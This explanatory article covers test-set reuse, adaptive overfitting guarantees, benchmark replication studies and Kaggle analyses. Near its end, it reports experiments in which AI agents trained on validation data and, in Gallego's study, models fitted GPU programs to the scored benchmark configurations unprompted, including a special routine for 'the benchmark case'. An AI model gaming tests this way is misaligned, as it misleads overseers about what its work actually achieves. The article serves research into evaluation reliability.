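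For rare failures, Bertran and colleagues give a tighter version based on the binomial distribution, which describes counts of failures directly. If a model has no violations in 300 cases, the upper limit on its true violation rate is about 1.9 percent at the first improvement and 7.1 percent at the seventh. If it has 15 violations, the limit at the seventh improvement is about 18 percent.

These limits hold only if the single bit is the only information from the test that can influence the model. The guarantee fails if an engineer reads the failed requests or if the model memorised the test during its initial training. Choosing the two limits after seeing how development went also invalidates it.

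*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar count to AI agents that revise themselves and reuse one benchmark to decide which revisions to keep. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only whether each revision was kept, and divides the allowed error among all possible histories of these decisions. The Ladder and its one-bit form track a single score, while *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the approach to tests with many weighted criteria.

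### The price of a fresh test set for every look

The obvious alternative is to throw each test set away after one use. Hubis and colleagues give the total number of cases this requires for *T* looks:

*n* = *T* · ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

At two-point accuracy and 95 percent confidence, one look takes about 4,600 cases and 40 looks take about 369,000. The cost is slightly more than proportional to the number of looks, because each test must also be a little more reliable for all 40 to be right together. The alternatives for 40 models compare as follows:

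| Procedure | Total cases needed |
|---|---|
| One shared set, all models fixed in advance | 9,200 |
| One shared set, one-bit Ladder, at most seven improvements | 25,800 |
| One shared set, pass or fail reported for every model | 40,100 |
| A fresh set for every model | 368,900 |
| One shared set, exact number of failures reported | 658,000 |

In the last row, a guarantee for exact scores on a reused set requires more test cases than replacing the set each time. A developer would need that many to rule out the worst case, but the typical error from reuse could be far smaller. All of the figures use Hoeffding's inequality, so tests of rare failures would need fewer cases than shown.

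Hubis and colleagues built a system around this arithmetic. The developer specifies how many versions of a model the test must support, and the system calculates how many cases to collect. It keeps the cases encrypted and, for each version, reports only which of a few ranges contains the gap between the validation and test scores. After the planned number of versions has been tested, the system releases the old test set to the developer as validation data and requests a new one. With five ranges, supporting eight versions at one-point accuracy and 90 percent confidence takes about 80,000 labelled cases.

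A company that needs only one reliable result can get it with fewer cases by setting aside a second set of 4,600 for a single test at the end. Kaggle similarly ranks final entries on cases not used for the public leaderboard. The company loses this advantage if the result is bad and it resumes development, because its next test on that set would reuse the same cases.

### What the guarantees leave out

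All these methods assume that the test cases are independent draws from one source, so they protect only the estimate for that source. In the earlier example, a well-protected test would have given a violation rate of about 5 percent instead of 1.7 percent, but the rate in real use would still have been 9 percent. Hubis and colleagues also assume that the source never changes, but say that it does change in many applications.

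*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study a developer who trains for whatever an evaluator measures. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on other tasks that matter. The paper proposes drawing the tasks at random from a private collection, so that the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up. How well this works depends on what the developer expects to be tested, since one who expects only English requests will still neglect requests in other languages.

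Repeating the evaluation weakens this incentive. Testing on more tasks per round makes scores less noisy, but also teaches the developer more about what the evaluator tends to choose. In their model, the loss from this narrowing is at most

4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + *F*)

after *t* rounds of *k* tasks each, where *F* is the number of tasks that exist and *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so the formula is informative only while *kt* is less than a third of *F*. With 100 tasks and five per round, that is six rounds. The evaluator can restore the incentive by continually adding tasks of new kinds.

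Truong and colleagues distinguish overfitting to a tester's preferences for certain kinds of case from overfitting to a fixed set of cases, the problem Blum and Hardt address. Choosing cases at random would not make a reused set of 300 requests accurate again. Reusing a test set can also reveal which kinds of case the tester favours. A fresh set chosen with the same preferences would not expose a model trained to suit them.

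### Use in safety evaluations

A search of research papers found no safety evaluation that uses Thresholdout, a Ladder or a similar mechanism, though a company could use one without publishing it. The closest practice is to restrict feedback informally. Google describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model's development team runs on tightly managed data, usually at the end of major training runs. Only high-level insights go back into training. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for manual red teaming, in which specialists try to provoke unsafe behaviour and pass on high-level findings.

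The outside group's report surely reveals less than giving engineers the failed prompts, but nobody has measured how much less. If the group had to choose one of 16 findings written in advance, its report would carry four bits of information, and the margin of error for the next model on a 300-case test would be 10.4 points. A free-form paragraph has so many possible versions that the theorem gives no useful limit on the error.

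Google DeepMind (2026) has run a pilot in which an outside evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. This helps prevent contamination, but the developer can still use any scores it receives to guide its choices.

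## What happened when researchers rebuilt well-known test sets?

Years of reuse caused far less overfitting to well-known test sets than the worst-case theory allows. When researchers ran old models on newly collected examples, most models scored lower but ranked in nearly the same order. The new examples were also harder than the old ones, which explains much of the drop.

### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

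CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. After researchers had competed on its 10,000 test pictures for almost ten years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, described in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

The CIFAR-10 pictures came from Tiny Images, a database of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword behind each CIFAR-10 picture by locating its exact duplicate in the database, then looked for new pictures under the same keywords, in the same proportions. The proportions matter because some classes have an unusual mix of keywords. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test.

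One author selected about 9,000 candidate pictures, following the instructions given to the students who had chosen the original ones. A second author removed unclear pictures. The team sampled about 2,000 of the rest, removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, and ran no classifier on the new set until it was complete.

All 30 models tested did worse on the new pictures. VGG and ResNet, two widely used types of neural network, fell from about 93 percent accuracy to about 85 percent. In the 2019 study, which tested a broader range of models, Recht and colleagues found drops of 3 to 15 percentage points. Sampling noise on 2,000 pictures is only about one point. Retuning the models' settings recovered about 0.6 points. About 8 percent of the old test pictures had near-duplicates in the training set, but this could explain at most one point of the drop.

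In the 2019 study, the researchers also rebuilt the official validation set of ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Most papers use this set as the test set. The researchers searched the photo site Flickr, as the original team had, for pictures from a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then saw grids of 48 pictures and clicked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids included some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could compare how often workers selected old and new ones. The researchers then chose ten new pictures per class so that the selection rates matched those of the originals.

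Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new pictures than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. A second measure counts a model as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses. On that measure, the best model dropped six points, equal to about five years of progress in the field.

### Why the order of the models matters

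If adaptive overfitting had caused these drops, the newest models should have had the largest ones, and their lead over older models should have shrunk on the new images. The newest models came after the most reuse of the old test images, so more of their apparent progress could have been specific to those images.

It grew instead. On both data sets, a straight line closely predicts a model's new accuracy from its old one:

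CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Two models that scored 93 and 97 percent on the old CIFAR-10 test would score about 84.5 and 91.2 percent on the new one, so the gap between them would grow from four points to almost seven. The rankings barely changed. The model with the highest score on the old ImageNet pictures came third on the new ones, behind two models it had only narrowly outscored before.

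A slope above one is weaker evidence than it seems, because a harder test can produce one without any help from overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill *s* and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the new pictures are harder by the same amount on average and equally varied. An increase in μ that lowers one model from 93 to 85 percent would lower another from 98.4 to 95.6 percent and a third from 85.6 to 73.3 percent. The real CIFAR-10 models with those old scores got 95.5 and 73.1 percent. Harder pictures alone can therefore account for the growing lead. But the close match also leaves little room for an extra penalty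 on the newest models, which is what adaptive overfitting should have added.

Reuse could still have inflated every model's old score by a similar amount, which would change neither the models' ranking nor the slope. Recht and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. Testing it would probably require a hidden half of the test set, which neither benchmark had.

### How much of the ImageNet drop came from the copying

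Selection frequency had a large effect on the size of the drop. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed incorrect labels by hand. They differed only in how often workers had to select a picture for it to qualify:

| Version of the new test | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
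| Every picture at 70% or more | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71 percent, so the matched version should have been about as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed why it was harder. Ten workers give only a rough measurement, since a picture that 70 percent of all workers would select has about a 15 percent chance of being selected by at least nine out of ten. Most Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, so a high count was often due to chance. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a similar filter, so their high counts were more often accurate. Matching the measured frequencies therefore paired original pictures with new ones that were less recognisable. The script that picked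 the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints introduced the same kind of error.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers to judge each picture again. The old pictures now averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7 percent, although the new ones had been slightly ahead in the first measurement. After adjusting for this difference and for the noise that remained even with 40 workers, they estimated that the accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. A different correction method gave a drop of 4.6 points. The original data also supported their explanation, since the drop grew from 12 to 14 points when they repeated the matching with judgements from five workers per picture instead of ten.

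Engstrom and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining 3.6 points came from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the pictures, or both. Their correction also lowered the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Newer models therefore no longer gained noticeably more on the new pictures than on the old ones, and up to about 8 percent of their apparent progress may not have carried over. The reanalysis removed most of the unexplained drop, but it also weakened one of the arguments that overfitting had played no part.

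### Tests that came with a hidden half

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, allows a cleaner comparison. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original government archive. The original description of the image processing was vague, so Yadav and Bottou adjusted their own version until its output matched the known training digits almost exactly.

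They then trained a range of models on the usual training set and compared error rates on the official and lost test digits:

| Model | Official 10,000 | Lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, an early image network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
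| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did worse on the lost digits, but by less than half a percentage point. In relative terms the increase was larger, and the best system's error rate was a third higher on the lost digits than on the official ones. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, except that ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which were almost tied, changed places. Comparisons between models held up better than absolute error rates partly because both models are tested on the same digits, so an easy or hard sample affects them alike.

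Reuse may not have caused all of this gap. Most of the individual differences are within sampling noise. They all point the same way, but every model was scored on the same official test set, so a slightly easy draw of 10,000 digits could have produced the whole pattern. The official digits were also not a perfectly random sample, since almost half came from a consecutive run by only 48 writers. Even *k*-nearest neighbours, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar training examples and has very little to tune, did slightly worse on the lost digits. Yadav and Bottou concluded that reuse does make test sets less reliable, though far less than people had feared, and that a change in the data is the greater danger.

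Kaggle competitions decide their final rankings using private test cases, which the site usually separates from the public ones at random. Participants submit predictions for both without knowing which are which. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

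Of the 120 competitions, 34 used accuracy as the score. In 29 of those, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two points, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy, as chance would predict. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores agreed closely even among the top tenth. In the second largest, the top tenth scored about one point lower on the private cases. The other 86 competitions used different scores and had similar results, though the available data did not allow equally precise tests.

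The five exceptions all had unusual test sets. One competition had not split its cases properly at random. Another had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part contained between 90 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers, which removed some of the small tests where overfitting should in theory be greatest. Their reason was that the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have made it larger. Still, the reassuring results come mainly from large tests. The researchers suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, which is over 30 times the size of the imaginary company's refusal test.

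A more sensitive analysis found possible traces of overfitting. For each submission to the four largest competitions, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the cases would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Large gaps were generally more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as expected if teams were adapting to the public cases. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, although many were probably similar. With hundreds of thousands of test cases, it can also detect gaps too small to matter.

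Roelofs and colleagues compared absolute scores rather than ranks, because noise alone can reshuffle hundreds of nearly tied submissions. Scores fell much less on Kaggle than on the rebuilt image tests, probably because randomly dividing a test set leaves almost no distribution shift between the two parts. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the site, also found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably.

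### New arithmetic problems for language models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, to test language models for contamination. They modelled GSM1k on GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

People wrote the new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original set, and discarded any problem where a second person reached a different answer. They then checked that the two sets were equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before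 GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. Scores fell for nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families, and for several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, had almost no drop. Even the models with large drops could do real arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half the new problems.

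Fresh problems alone can't distinguish contamination from adaptive overfitting, so the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the old test problems. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops on the fresh problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

Several models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops although it assigned the old problems relatively low probability. The researchers suspect that its training passed on information about the correct reasoning without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was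 probably only part of the explanation. They suggested that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen checkpoints by their benchmark scores. Choosing checkpoints this way would be adaptive overfitting, but the study could not measure how much it contributed to the drops.

GSM1k is also an exception to the general pattern that rankings stay the same on rebuilt tests. Among models that scored above 70 percent on the old problems, some did equally well or better on the new ones, while others scored much lower. The drops were uneven, so a model that lost eight points would fall below one that started seven points lower and lost none. The image classifiers had mostly been trained on the same data, whereas the language models' developers had used different data and may have differed in how carefully they kept the test out of it.

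### Tuning 36,000 models

In 2026, Fregonara and colleagues avoided these uncertainties by deliberately tuning models on the test set. For each run, they made a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets, then trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings such as the learning rate. They picked the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared their test scores. The difference is the inflation from tuning on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight types of model on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

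Two of the benchmarks were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a simplified variant of MNIST. The other three were language tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether one sentence implies another (RTE).

| Benchmark | Test cases | Average inflation | Range across model types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 points | 0.08 to 0.18 |
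| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 points | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 points | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 points | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 points | 1.26 to 2.81 |

Tuning on the test inflated the average score for each of the 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, with the largest effects on the smallest tests. The average inflation on each benchmark was between about half and one standard error of a single test score. Choosing the best of 30 equally good models with independent errors would inflate the score by about two standard errors, well above what was observed. For 35 of the 40 combinations, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary variation raises some scores and lowers others, while tuning on the test always raises them.

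The researchers also ran their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new pictures that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models tuned on the test set averaged 86.1 percent accuracy and those tuned on the validation set averaged 86.2 percent, so the small advantage that the test-set-tuned models had on the original pictures disappeared.

These figures also help explain the original CIFAR-10 drop. The models tuned on validation data averaged 93.9 percent on random held-out pictures from the original collection, almost eight points more than on the new pictures. Their settings had not been tuned on those held-out pictures, and only about a sixth of them came from the official test set that researchers had reused for years. Adaptive overfitting to that test set could therefore explain little of the gap, which suggests that the old and new pictures differ.

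Average rankings hardly changed when the researchers tuned models on test data instead of validation data. On three benchmarks, the eight types of model finished in the same order either way. On each of the other two, one pair of practically tied neighbours swapped places, but the winner stayed the same. These rankings average 30 runs, however, and a developer usually has only one. Within single runs, tuning on test data changed the order of between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs on average, which was less than the difference between two runs that both used validation data.

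The models' ranking stayed the same only when every model had the same advantage. When the researchers tuned one model at a time on the test set and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up the average rankings. A leaderboard that mixes the two practices would therefore favour developers who tune on the test set.

The experiment also leaves out much of real development. It drew all 30 settings at random, without using earlier scores, so the inflation comes only from keeping the best of the 30. Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods which use earlier results to choose the next settings, including tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps.

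## Why did years of reuse do so little damage?

Ordinary research seems to extract far less information from a test set than a deliberate attacker could. Researchers have proposed several reasons, which can all be true at once. A 2026 experiment with AI research agents directly tested two of these reasons and supported both. But in another 2026 experiment, AI models fitted their programs to a benchmark without being asked.

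### Ignoring small differences

Unlike the majority-vote attacker, researchers may respond mainly to clear improvements. They try an idea, build on it if it beats the best model so far, and drop it otherwise. Working this way, they learn little more from the test than they would through a Ladder, so they get much of its protection without using one. Mania and colleagues attribute this explanation to Blum and Hardt.

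Responding only to record scores could make a large difference. Suppose a field scores 1,000 models on 50,000 test cases, and ten of the models set a record. If researchers respond only to the records, they get at most about 71 bits of information from the test. The counting argument for the one-bit Ladder then gives a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points for the tenth record-setter. If they respond to every exact score, they could get more than 15,000 bits, and the margin for the last model is 33 percentage points.

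This explanation depends on how researchers behave, because someone who reads individual failures, or combines several near misses, learns more than the list of records contains. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt proposed a related explanation, that researchers make little use of results from the distant past. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) calls the idea interesting but untestable.

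### Similar models

When models make similar mistakes, a developer who tests many of them has fewer chances to find one that scores well by luck. Mania and colleagues measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet classifiers, defined for each pair as the share of pictures on which both models are right or both are wrong. Similarity averaged 85 percent over all 2,145 pairs, compared with the 62 percent expected if models of the same accuracy made mistakes independently.

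The test scores of two equally accurate models can differ only because of pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If each model is right on 75.6 percent of all pictures and their mistakes are independent, their scores on 50,000 test pictures would typically differ by about 136 pictures. If they are both right or both wrong on 85 percent of pictures, the typical difference falls to 87. So when one model's score is accurate, the other's is less likely to be far off.

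Taking the similarity between models into account increased the number that could be evaluated on the same test set about fourfold, from 257,397 to roughly a million. But for a given number of models, it shrinks the margin of error by only about 4 percent.

Mania and colleagues got a much larger figure, about 100 million models, by assuming that every model gets certain easy pictures right and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Real models don't quite fit this assumption. All 66 were wrong on the same 4.7 percent of the pictures, which would almost never happen if their mistakes on hard pictures were independent. Mania and colleagues expect this extra agreement to make overfitting even harder, but Arora and Zhang object that the assumption is difficult to verify.

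Models also stayed similar in an automated search that used earlier results to choose new network designs for CIFAR-10. Twenty designs picked at random from the search averaged 96.8 percent accuracy and agreed on 97.5 percent of pictures, compared with about 94 percent if their mistakes had been independent. This similarity increased the number of models the test could support about tenfold. It probably also helps explain why Fregonara and colleagues found less inflation from tuning on the test set than 30 independent models would have produced.

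All these gains apply to models fixed in advance. When researchers choose models adaptively, the similarity of all the models they might have built also matters, but they can measure it only among the models they did build. Mania and colleagues also left open why the models are so similar and whether models outside image classification are similar too.

### Many possible answers

ImageNet's 1,000 classes make the majority-vote attack much harder. The scores of random lists vary less when there are more classes, so each score gives the attacker less information. On 50,000 cases, a random list's score has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points with two possible answers and 0.014 points with 1,000.

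Feldman and colleagues proved that an attacker who starts with no information about the answers can exceed the accuracy of random guessing by at most about

√(*k*/(*nm*))

after *k* scores on *n* cases with *m* classes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reaching the same error therefore takes roughly *m* times as many scores as on a test with two possible answers. This full benefit lasts only while *k* is below about *n*/*m*, which is 50 for ImageNet. Beyond that point, the limit grows in proportion to *k*.

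A real developer starts with a good model, which removes much of the uncertainty about the test answers. Feldman and colleagues simulated an attacker who had an ImageNet classifier with 75.1 percent accuracy and could submit 5,200 lists of answers. Using the classifier's confidence in each class as a starting point raised the test score by only 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 pictures where the classifier was least confident raised it by 1.44 points. The attacker gained 3.0 points by doing this and also choosing only between the classifier's two best guesses for each picture. One of those two guesses was right for 85.3 percent of pictures, so the attacker faced something close to a two-class problem instead of a 1,000-class one.

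Even so, thousands of carefully designed submissions gained only three points, and researchers are unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. The number of classes is a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10, which has only ten.

### Short recipes

A successful model may also be simple to describe. Writing out its many parameters would take a very long message, but researchers choose only a training recipe, and training sets the parameters, starting from random values. If a short message is enough to reproduce the result, the description-length theorem limits how far the model can have overfitted.

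The length of the message depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created, then fell asleep. The referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because that technique is older than ImageNet. "Use batch normalization" would need a full explanation, because the technique was invented later and may have become popular because it did well on this test set.

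Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two ImageNet models for this referee and estimated their length in bits. The ranges below come from different ways of counting English text and different assumptions about what the referee knows:

| Model | Test error (top five guesses) | Length of description | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
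| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

The shortest descriptions assume that the referee knows the methods of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Without that assumption, the descriptions are hundreds of bits longer. AlexNet's developers had worked on data from the 2010 competition and published methods that were reused in later models. Arora and Zhang argue that these methods may therefore not have been influenced by the 2012 test images.

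The limits rule out a collapse in accuracy, which the worst-case theory could not do after so many years of reuse. But they are still loose, since even the most favourable one allows ResNet-152's true error rate to be up to 65 percent higher than its test error. They also depend on Arora and Zhang's judgement of what a sleeping expert would understand.

### Rankings instead of accuracies

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, 2026), Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because measured accuracies often don't carry over even to similar data. On this view, benchmarks could keep guiding research even though their scores were unreliable.

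His strongest example is ImageNot, a data set that researchers built from noisy web data to differ as much as possible from ImageNet, except in size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If researchers had chosen those designs to suit quirks of the ImageNet test pictures, the order should have changed.

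Hardt thinks rankings are less dependable for language models, whose training data outsiders don't know. A worse model can rank higher if its developer trained it on material closer to the test, which may have happened with some of the arithmetic models that Zhang and colleagues examined. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

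### Testing the explanations with AI agents

Bertran and colleagues replaced the sleeping referee with an AI agent. A fresh agent remembers nothing from an earlier run, so the researchers could control exactly what it learned about the test. They used three kinds of agent, all running on Claude Opus:

1. An explorer repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its exact score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds.
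2. Each time a model set a new best score, a compressor read the record of the search and wrote a recipe of at most 64 or 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.
3. A reproducer received only the recipe, the training data and some basic code. It trained a model without seeing any validation examples or scores.

A further held-out set, which no agent could see, showed whether the explorers had overfitted. Their validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The researchers counted a reproduction as successful if its validation score was no more than 5 percent worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. By this measure, 38 of the 41 recipes worked at 32 tokens, the same number as at 64:

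| Task | Validation examples | Recipes tested | Successful at 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Generating CIFAR-100 pictures | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
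| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 pictures | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |

The recipes list familiar methods and a few settings. One for the sentiment task specifies which existing language model to adapt, how fast to train it and when to stop. For Wikipedia text, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, which the compressor wrote in dense shorthand. The researchers shortened this recipe step by step and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at eight, when the recipe left out details such as the batch size.

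The 5 percent criterion is too loose to be informative on some tasks. Reproducers with an empty recipe reached about 91 percent accuracy on sentiment and 79 percent on income. Both are within 5 percent of the explorers' best results, about 94 and 82 percent, so they would also have counted as successes. The gene task is more convincing because reproducers averaged 62 percent without a recipe, while the best explorers reached about 75 percent, and all four short recipes worked. Across the six tasks where the researchers tried empty recipes, none of the resulting models came close to the later models that reproducers built from real recipes.

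The experiment gives mainly empirical support for the short-recipe explanation, because the formal guarantee for 32 tokens is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the theorem gives a margin of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues note that this calculation treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas real recipes come from a much smaller set. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model. A close match between the two models suggests that the explorer's was equally simple but doesn't prove it.

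The reproducers also knew far more than Arora and Zhang's referee. Claude had probably read about methods that became popular because they did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a short recipe could rely on knowledge that those test sets had shaped. Bertran and colleagues point out that explorers still needed many rounds to find good models and that very short recipes failed. They suggest repeating the experiment on data collected after the agent's training. The synthetic gene data partly address this concern, since they are not a well-known benchmark.

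The second part of the experiment tested whether researchers need exact scores. The explorers started again, but learned only whether each model beat the best so far. Over three runs per task, they did as well as explorers with exact scores, or slightly better, on the held-out data for all eight tasks. The agents seem to have been choosing between options that differed enough for a yes or no to identify the better one. This makes the first explanation more plausible, but it shows only that agents can do without exact scores. Human researchers might still use them when available.

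On the five classification tasks, one-bit feedback also came with guaranteed margins of error, which were between 0.6 and 2.5 points with at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. Validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points, and all the differences fell within the margins.

### Making the agents overfit

Bertran and colleagues then tried to produce overfitting that short recipes could not reproduce. They told explorers that their sole objective was to maximize the validation score, and gave them the validation examples and answers. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 pictures to 200, with a tenth of the labels wrong.

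The explorers soon began to train on the validation examples. Of the 102 models that set a new best score, 38 scored more than 10 percent higher, in relative terms, on the validation set than on held-out data. Recipes of up to 128 tokens did not reproduce the validation score of any of these 38. They also failed for six of the other 64, so a failed reproduction was a good but imperfect sign of overfitting.

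We can learn little from this result about the subtler damage from repeatedly evaluating on the same examples. Training on the validation examples is contamination, which the reproducers could not have copied because they had no access to those examples and were told to ignore any part of a recipe that mentioned them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse. They also changed the instructions and the access to data at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the agents would have cheated without encouragement.

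### Programs that recognise the benchmark

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found that AI models can fit their work to a benchmark without any such encouragement. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors in 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. Each run lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw the best program so far and detailed feedback on the latest attempt, then wrote a new version. The new version replaced the best one if it scored higher.

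The score depended on how fast the program ran in a few configurations, typically three, that differed in settings such as grid size. The task descriptions required programs that would work in general. After each run, Gallego measured the final program once on a configuration that the search had not used.

The 65 runs produced 53 programs that were at least 5 percent faster than the original on the scored configurations. Sixteen of these, or 30 percent, failed to carry the improvement over to the held-out one. An AI auditor examined why, and Gallego reviewed its findings:

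| Cause of the failure | Programs |
|---|---|
| Tuned for the scored configurations and neglected others | 9 |
| Gave wrong answers in code that the scored configurations never used | 2 |
| Used a strategy that suited the scored sizes or data | 3 |
| Had no room to improve because the hardware was at its limit | 2 |

In one cryptographic task, a setting called *d* was 2 in every scored configuration. Opus added a special routine for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes. This made the program about eight times as fast on the scored configurations, but 10 percent slower than the original on the held-out configuration, where *d* was 3.

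Other programs were fitted to the benchmark less visibly. In another task, Opus doubled the program's speed on the scored configurations by rewriting a shared routine, a change that a search of the code for special cases would have missed. But the held-out configuration used the routine many more times at once, which overloaded the processor's fastest memory and cut the program's speed to a third of the original.

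The 30 percent figure also leaves out some programs that passed unfairly. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and several programs included a routine written for it. Gallego repeated these tasks with and without the revealing details, and found four programs whose routines disappeared when he removed those details. One of these programs, by GPT-5.5, had run 2.31 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. Without the details, its replacement ran at 0.68 times the original speed.

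The rates are rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task once. The auditor's categories are also uncertain. A second AI grader agreed with 15 of 21 classifications. It agreed on 18 when asked only whether a program was fitted to the benchmark or had failed for innocent reasons.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

The number of test cases is probably the most important difference. Bertran and colleagues mostly used thousands of validation examples, while Gallego's models had about three configurations to satisfy. Gallego calculated the margin of error, assuming that the configurations were random draws and that a model learned only one bit per round for ten rounds. With three configurations, it would be larger than the entire range of possible scores. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations.

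A short recipe therefore offers little protection against overfitting on a tiny test. "Use a special routine when *d* is 2" is only a few tokens long, but it can fit a benchmark in which *d* is always 2. An instruction that short could hardly describe the quirks of 5,000 pictures.

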